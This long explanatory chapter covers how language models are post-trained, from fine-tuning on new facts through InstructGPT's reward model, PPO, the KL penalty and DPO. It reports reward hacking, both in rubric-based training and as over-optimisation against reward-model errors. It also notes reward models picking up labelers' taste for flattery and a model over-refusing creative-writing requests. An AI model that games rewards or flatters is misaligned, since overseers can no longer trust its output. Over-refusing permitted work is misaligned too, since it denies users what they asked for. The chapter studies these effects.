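Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first asked the base model each question many times, with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

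The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had picked up few of them and they did little harm. Removing them from the data gave almost the same results. After 50 epochs, the model had learned them all and did worse on the test. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples).

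For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything.

The damage was greatest when the training data contained only unknown facts, with test accuracy of 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on facts that the base model sometimes got right gave higher test accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts it always got right (40.5%), perhaps because the model learned to handle less certain cases.

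These were one-line questions about places and people, and the number of epochs at which training starts to do harm will differ for other data. Still, the result is a reason for caution about choosing the length of training by ratings, as OpenAI did, because raters may not notice when a model starts getting familiar facts wrong.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect with newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy stayed high when they trained only on known facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, and that mixing the old facts back in helped only partly.

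There are two main explanations for why training on new facts can make a model less accurate. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has the facts, or storing a new fact may disturb similar ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts. Some were about made-up places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and others used random strings of characters as names. The realistic names caused errors about real cities such as Milan, and the errors increased with the number of new facts. The random names caused almost none, even with a million new facts. A general habit of answering without the facts should have caused errors in both cases, so the results support the second explanation. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned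 the new facts.

But Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model used to get right. Becker and colleagues found evidence of the habit on questions that a model never could answer. They broke the volunteers' answers, which were ordinary instruction data, into separate claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model about each. The model could not consistently recall 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

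They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of known claims in the other answers. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

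All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained purely on known claims refused often. It made about 1,600 fewer supported claims than the 50% version and, based on the percentages, about 4,000 fewer unsupported ones. That is a good trade-off for a user who can't check a biography. But a model that Becker and colleagues trained in a similar way also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

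Later training can also change this behaviour. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on the public 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The version with only SFT refused 9 times, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, the model refused 200 times. The share of supported claims rose to 45.7%, and their number rose from 4,638 to 5,230.

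## Turning labelers' rankings into a reward

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Someone who would struggle to write a limerick can still tell which of two is funnier. Given two drafts of an email to a landlord, a labeler who has never thought about notice periods may well prefer the one that comes with a reminder to check the lease. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) calls this the "generator-verifier gap" and says it makes reinforcement learning possible.

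Unlike a demonstration, a comparison shows that one answer is worse than another. Both answers come from the model, so labelers judge the mistakes it actually makes. Most of the answers InstructGPT's labelers compared came from versions fine-tuned only with supervised learning, and some from versions that had also been through reinforcement learning.

Judging is still hard when an answer contains errors that only an expert would notice. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip comparisons that required expertise they didn't have. This kept some bad judgments out of the data, but presumably also left fewer comparisons on specialist subjects.

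### From a ranking to a score

For each prompt, a labeler read four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, noted problems such as invented facts, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Labelers were welcome to tie answers that seemed about equally good, and OpenAI left tied pairs out of the training.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI removed ties. Ranking nine answers takes far less work than making 36 separate comparisons.

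The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI replaced its last layer, which normally produces a probability for every possible next token, with one that produces a single number. The model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For one prompt, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where

- θ stands for the reward model's parameters, which training adjusts
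- N is the number of pairs from the prompt, and the sum runs over all of them
- x is the prompt
- y₁ is the answer in a pair that the labeler preferred, and y₂ is the other one
- r(x, y) is the score that the model gives to answer y
- σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), a function that turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0 higher than the other. Then σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model has predicted a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer that answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Other differences give:

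| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3.0 | 5% | 3.05 |

If a labeler ranks four answers and the model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 from best to worst, the scores differ by 1 in three pairs, by 2 in two pairs and by 3 in one. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.21.

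The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so OpenAI shifted the scores to give the labelers' own demonstrations an average of zero. If a poem scores higher than a piece of legal advice, that is no evidence that the poem was more useful to the person who asked for it than the advice was to the person who asked for that.

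The loss doesn't include the strength of a preference either. Whether a labeler finds one answer slightly better written or finds the other dangerous, the training data record only which answer ranked higher. The ratings from 1 to 7 would have given some idea of the difference, but the loss doesn't use them.

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT models of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict labelers' choices somewhat better, but it was less stable in training and took much more compute to use.

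### Why pairs from one prompt stay together

When a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one large dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it could adjust to the same answer at eight different points in training. Some pairs also add little information, such as A and C when the labeler has ranked A above B and B above C.

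The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so that the model adjusted to them together. This greatly improved its predictions on new comparisons. It also took less computation, since the model could score each of the nine answers once and reuse those scores for all 36 pairs. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gave every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as one with four.

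Even with this arrangement, OpenAI trained the reward model for only one pass over the data, because more passes quickly made its predictions worse. Overfitting mattered more here than in supervised fine-tuning, because the reward model's only purpose is to predict new comparisons.

### Whose preferences the score reflects

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took the writing test, flagged sensitive text, and ranked answers to customers' prompts. The researchers had done the same flagging and ranking tasks, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group.

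Most of the labelers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, about 22% (roughly four people) were Filipino, another 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older.

Ouyang and colleagues' own preferences affected the score because they chose labelers who tended to agree with them, wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Their instructions put helpfulness first for demonstrations and comparisons, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations, since the researchers said these were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned priorities that differed from the researchers' own. They write that putting helpfulness second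 in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request.

OpenAI's customers also influenced the reward model, since they supplied most of its prompts and so determined which kinds of answers the labelers compared. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

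### What the agreement tests show

To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons. In a separate measurement, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same two companies without a screening test, produced no training data and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labelers' rate was normal for this sort of work.

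Labelers could agree about 73% of the time because they agree completely on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, or because they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. Every comparison has a generally preferred answer in the second case, but fewer than half do in the first. A reward model could match a given labeler at most about 73% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second, by always choosing the more popular answer. With one labeler per comparison, the training data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

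Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences among the labelers they had trained on and 69.6% among the held-out labelers. If the models had mostly learned individual quirks, the drop would have been much larger. In a test of the finished system, the separately hired labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did.

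These results are good evidence that one contractor's preferences carry over to another doing the same job, but much weaker evidence about users. The labelers all came from the same two companies and judged prompts from the same service. If they all misread the tenant's request as asking for formal notice, they would agree 100% of the time, and a reward model trained on some of them would predict the others perfectly, but the tenant would still get a letter she didn't want.

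OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it released InstructGPT, writing that it needed to study broader groups of users and requests that people disagree about.

### Averages that hide disagreement

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The loss is lowest when A scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap is the same whether 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, or everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses A 60% of the time, so you can't tell these cases apart from one score for each answer. The next stage of training favours high-scoring answers, so the model may learn to give A to everyone.

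How much this matters depends on whether disagreement comes mostly from carelessness or from real differences in what people want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgments from two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been available only in combined form. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then examined samples of these disagreements by hand to find the causes. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

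| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A mistake that some people missed or thought minor |

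Most of these disagreements were about what users wanted, so more careful labeling wouldn't have settled them. For example, when a user asked the model to act as a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

*Diverging Preferences* found that reward models favoured one answer almost as strongly on pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. In principle, the pairwise loss should lead to small score differences on divisive pairs. One model, trained to predict combined helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when people agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual judgment did not solve the problem, probably because the models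 had not learned to recognise from the text which pairs would divide people.

Raters' judgments can also differ by social group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then tuned seven models separately on each group's ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. This modest effect shows that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour even when the prompts stay the same.

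The same study compared ways of combining ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking the majority's view by 0.158. Training only on answers with unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but that dataset was much smaller because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that the larger loss comes from discarding minority ratings. But a less toxic model doesn't necessarily serve each group of raters better.

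Recruiting more varied raters does not help if all the answers they see are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among answers selected to reflect different values, such as a religious or a secular outlook. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers from 21 language models, however, almost all favored a secular outlook and self-expression over security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

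This limits what a reward model can learn. Someone grieving may want an answer that draws on their faith, but if all the candidate answers are secular, their ranking won't show it. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Models trained on comparisons of the more varied answers could learn any of the values tested, while models trained on the usual samples barely changed. The survey used prompts and answers chosen to bring out differences in values, so it probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

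InstructGPT's labelers also ranked answers from a few closely related models, and we can't tell from their rankings what they would have preferred to see instead.

### Groups, individuals and the public

Before replacing the average, developers have to decide what should take its place. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 papers on the subject and distinguishes three aims. Suppose a user asks whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model could present the main views people hold. It could argue from a perspective the user specifies, such as the needs of people who have difficulty walking. Or it could give each answer as often as people in some population do. A model that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

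In 2022, OpenAI wrote that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text particularly affects a minority, and that it was studying how to condition models on the values of more specific populations. A calculation by Wu and Bodhwani shows why results for each group matter. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A, a model that swaps these figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

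But averaging ratings within a group also hides disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of each group agreed on toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every group they used for tuning scored between 0.33 and 0.44, so a reward model for women or for conservatives would misrepresent many members of that group.

Personalisation goes further and estimates a reward for each person. The difficulty is that one person rarely makes enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) deals with this by learning a small number of scoring functions that everyone shares, and a set of weights for each person:

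rₙ(x, y) = wₙ₁v₁(x, y) + … + wₙₖvₖ(x, y),

where v₁ to vₖ are the shared functions and wₙ₁ to wₙₖ are person n's weights, which add up to 1. If one function mostly captures brevity and another warmth, a person who likes short answers will have a high weight on the first. In practice, training determines the functions, and they need not have such clear meanings.

A different approach keeps one reward model for everyone but has it estimate how much opinions vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes several such models, including some that predict an average score and the spread around it. *Diverging Preferences* also tested models that predict a range of scores. They were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs that divided labelers from pairs that labelers agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores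 1. A developer could use such a model to find requests where the assistant should ask a question or offer alternatives.

Personalisation suits the most common disagreements in the table above, which concern length and format. It works less well when an answer affects other people. For example, someone who enjoys abusive messages would have a reward model that favours such messages. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that models tuned for particular groups can still affect everyone else, and no training process could satisfy everybody at once.

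Some researchers therefore ask the public to help set the rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public deliberate on the principles a model should follow. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* combines public input with personalisation. Its method learns a reward for each person, applies a democratic filter, and then uses some of the personal rewards as a jury. Public input makes most sense for questions that affect people other than the user, such as when a model should refuse. It does little to establish what a user meant by a particular request.

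### Checklists written for each prompt

A single score also doesn't show why one answer beat another. Many developers now experiment with giving each prompt its own checklist, or rubric, which breaks the quality of an answer into separate questions.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, several models of different sizes answer a prompt, and a larger model lists all the ways an answer could fail. It turns these into yes/no questions, such as whether the text contains three commas, and gives each a weight. A judge model then scores new answers on each question, and a small program checks things that can be counted. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences derived from these scores, and it improved on all five benchmarks. Training with conventional reward models improved some results and worsened others, though one reward model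 beat the checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a checklist with an overall score. Their system writes the checklist from the prompt alone, before the model in training produces any answers, so that every answer faces the same criteria. The reward is

R = (s₁ + s₂ + αs₃) / (2 + α),

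where s₁ is the weighted share of the checklist that an answer satisfies, s₂ is the share of automatic checks it passes, s₃ is a judge model's overall rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the overall rating counts. For prompts with nothing to check automatically, the formula omits s₂ and divides by 1 + α.

Suppose the tenant asks for an email of under 100 words. The checklist might include giving the moving date (weight 5), being polite (3) and mentioning the return of the keys (2). If the answer meets the first two fully and the third partly, which counts as half, s₁ is (5 + 3 + 1)/10, or 0.9. If the email is short enough, s₂ is 1. With an overall rating of 0.8 and α set to 1, the reward is 2.7/3, or 0.9. A developer can see where the answer lost marks. But the tenant's deposit and notice period affect the reward only if the checklist's author includes them or the judge considers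 them.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised four models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. When used to rank answers, the best version scored 85.1 on RewardBench v2, compared with 84.1 for a leading conventional reward model, but it scored lower than that model on a second test. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which writes new criteria for each pair of answers, reports a larger advantage over the best open conventional model, with an average of 89.4 compared with 84.3 across four tests. Checklists can therefore match or exceed a single learned score, but they require a large model to judge every answer.

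Checklists also change whose preferences the reward reflects. Weng and colleagues used no human preference judgments; GPT-5 wrote the checklists and another language model judged the answers, so the preferences are those that developers trained into each model. People can write the criteria instead. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts for which experts had prepared about seven yes/no criteria each. After training, the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers became a third shorter. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers reported the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts.

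A checklist is still a substitute for what the user needs, and a model can satisfy it without giving a better answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models judge the results. During training, a common error by the judge was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A more accurate judge made far fewer such mistakes, but this didn't solve the problem. The three models preferred the answers written after training when they used the checklists, but preferred the ones from before training when they judged without them. The newer answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the checklists mostly rewarded answers for including things, which encouraged the model to write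 more and make more claims.

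## Training the model to earn the reward

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the language model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Labelers took no part in this step, so their preferences affected it only through the reward model's scores.

### One round of training

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model over 256,000 episodes, with one answer per episode. Each time, the program drew a customer's prompt at random, the language model wrote an answer of up to about 1,000 tokens, and the reward model scored the finished answer. The language model picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt could produce different answers. The episodes ran in 500 batches of 512, with about eight answers per prompt over the full run.

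Training should make an answer more likely if it scores higher than the model's usual answers to that prompt. A score of 1.2 is good if those answers usually get 0.5, and bad if they usually get 2. RLHF therefore uses another network, the value model, to estimate the score the language model can expect. OpenAI started this network as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model. The actual score minus the estimate is called the advantage. Training raises the probabilities of the answer's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative.

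The algorithm that makes these adjustments is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its main feature is a limit on how far the model can move in response to one batch. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the model gave "lease" a probability of 0.10 in an answer that did better than expected. Raising the probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.12, and after that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. The model then writes new answers and can move again. As a result, PPO limits the speed of change but not the total distance the model travels from its starting point.

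Because each episode ends after a single answer, the training never includes the user's reply. If the model asks the tenant how much notice her lease requires, the reward model scores only the question, not the better email the model could have written after she replied. The model will learn to ask such questions only if labelers tended to rank them highly.

### The three parts of the objective

The full objective for InstructGPT was to maximise

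E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)],

where

- E stands for an average over many examples
- x is a customer's prompt and y is the answer that the model in training writes
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model, its starting point, gives to the same answer
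- z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text
- β and γ are weights, which OpenAI set to 0.02 and 27.8.

The reward term moves the model beyond imitation. Without it, the model would have no reason to prefer a labeler's best sort of answer to an average one. (For GPT-4, OpenAI added a further reward for responding safely to harmful requests.)

The middle term penalizes the model for drifting away from the SFT model. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so researchers call this term the KL penalty. The reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT models, and the penalty keeps the model close to that kind of text, which the reward model can score more reliably. It also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

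Suppose two possible answers to a prompt have these scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio | 60 | 10 |
| Penalty at β = 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The reward model scores A higher, but training favours B. If both answers have 100 tokens, a log ratio of 60 means that each token in A is on average about 1.8 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, and the whole answer is about 10²⁶ times as likely. Each token in B is on average only 1.1 times as likely. A may be full of phrases that happen to score well. With β at 0.01, both answers would score 1.4 after the penalty, and with no penalty A would score higher.

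When Ouyang and colleagues tried different weights, labelers rated the models highest at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2. With a weight of 2, the penalties in the example would be 120 and 20, and the difference in reward would hardly matter. But the penalty applies to improvements as well as tricks. If the SFT model rarely warns tenants about notice periods, an answer with a warning has a high log ratio and gets the same penalty as flattering nonsense.

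The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text. This keeps the model from losing abilities that customers' prompts seldom require. OpenAI added the term after early versions did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from. If training pushes its score high enough, the language model starts to gain score from the reward model's errors, and its answers get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

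Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model with PPO to score well on the smaller reward models.

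The gold reward rose at first and then fell, although the smaller model's score went on rising. A simple formula fitted the gold reward:

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). At e times that distance, about 2.7 times as far, the formula gives a gold reward of zero, so the model is no better than when it started. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

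Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers are consistently better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model then writes answers longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

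At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. This is consistent with the labelers' poor ratings at a weight of zero, because OpenAI trained those models for a fixed number of episodes, and without a penalty they could move too far from the starting model in that time. The result suggests that a developer could get a similar benefit by stopping at the right moment, though Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on the training settings.

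Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns from the kind of answers the language model now writes. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold reward. OpenAI could repeat InstructGPT's last two steps in this way.

A newer study links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

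√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their theory treats the true quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The permitted divergence sets a similar limit, because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the rare best answers.

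If K is smaller than log M, the developer leaves some of the feedback unused. If K is larger, further optimisation brings no more improvement and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, the ceiling on improvement rises slowly as feedback grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gold reward, or about 95–96% when they added realistic noise to the labels. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for slowly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers picked or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, instead of training the model with PPO.

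Both experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels, which was another model. They leave out the gap that matters most to users, between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, such as when a labeler picks an answer that only seems to do the job. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted labelers' choices would reproduce their oversights and any preference for flattery, and no value of β would remove them.

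### The alignment tax

The first InstructGPT models trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no solved examples in the prompt. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph. DROP's questions also require steps such as counting or sorting. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four sentences best continues a passage.

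| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO without pretraining text | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Adding the pretraining term recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost on SQuAD and two-thirds of that lost on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP, where most of the decline had already appeared in the SFT model.

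With solved examples in the prompt, the final model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD (69.9 against 69.8) and came close on DROP (33.3 against 35.3), but still trailed by 3 points on translation. Some of the DROP loss may therefore come from the form of the answers. The test measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Solved examples show it the expected form. Not every score fell, since PPO without pretraining text raised accuracy from 56% to 70% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

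On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues found that a pretraining weight of 20 or more restored the SQuAD and DROP scores with little loss of reward. They also tried a seemingly simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, which also holds the model near its starting point. With the original GPT-3 as the reference, the scores did not fully recover even at a KL weight of 2.0, which is 100 times the usual value, and the reward fell sharply.

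This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it limits the changes that earn reward and does little to constrain how the model handles a passage from a French newspaper. The pretraining term trains the model directly on such passages without restricting changes to its answers to customers. Even so, when the researchers doubled the length of training, the small model's SQuAD and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's.

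Adding the pretraining term barely changed labelers' ratings, so a developer who relied on ratings alone would have missed the losses on public NLP tests. Customers' requests rarely resembled these tests. OpenAI was concerned about the losses mainly because people are less likely to adopt an aligned model if it is worse at tasks they care about.

### What the training cost

This stage took far less computation than pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning used another 4.9, bringing the total to about 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

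Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. This was partly because the model had to write every answer before learning from it, and other networks had to score the answer and estimate its value. OpenAI also trained the model on eight pretraining passages for every answer, or about two million passages in all. The compute comparison doesn't include the labelers' work.

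### The models that customers used

Customers who tried InstructGPT in early 2022 were probably not using a model trained with PPO. In January 2022 OpenAI said that the deployed models were trained with a "slightly different training method" but didn't describe it. The company later described the method in an index of its models for researchers.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), a study of the models on the API, reports that OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, was the first of the series that OpenAI trained with PPO and a reward model. Scale AI, OpenAI's labeling contractor, also gives details of the training.

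FeedME uses human judgments only to choose which answers the model should imitate. It has no reward model to exploit, and training ignores the difference between a fair answer and a terrible one. Findings about text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, are therefore not evidence about PPO, even though OpenAI called the model InstructGPT.

Customers could see a difference when OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* found that it wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002 in response to identical prompts. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern if the reward model favoured length. But Scale judged the additional text typically useful, so labelers may have preferred fuller answers. OpenAI may also have changed more than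 the training method between the two models.

### Direct preference optimization

PPO is hard to run because the developer needs four models (the model being trained, a fixed copy of the SFT model, a reward model and a value model) and has to generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

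Direct preference optimization (DPO) begins with the same goal as PPO, to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward, a formula gives the probabilities of the ideal model:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The ideal model's probability for each answer is proportional to the SFT model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If β is 0.1 and the SFT model gives two answers the same probability, the ideal model makes an answer with a reward 0.1 higher 2.7 times as likely as the other. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, so the formula is impractical to use directly.

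Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward model's loss, which uses only the difference between their scores. What remains is

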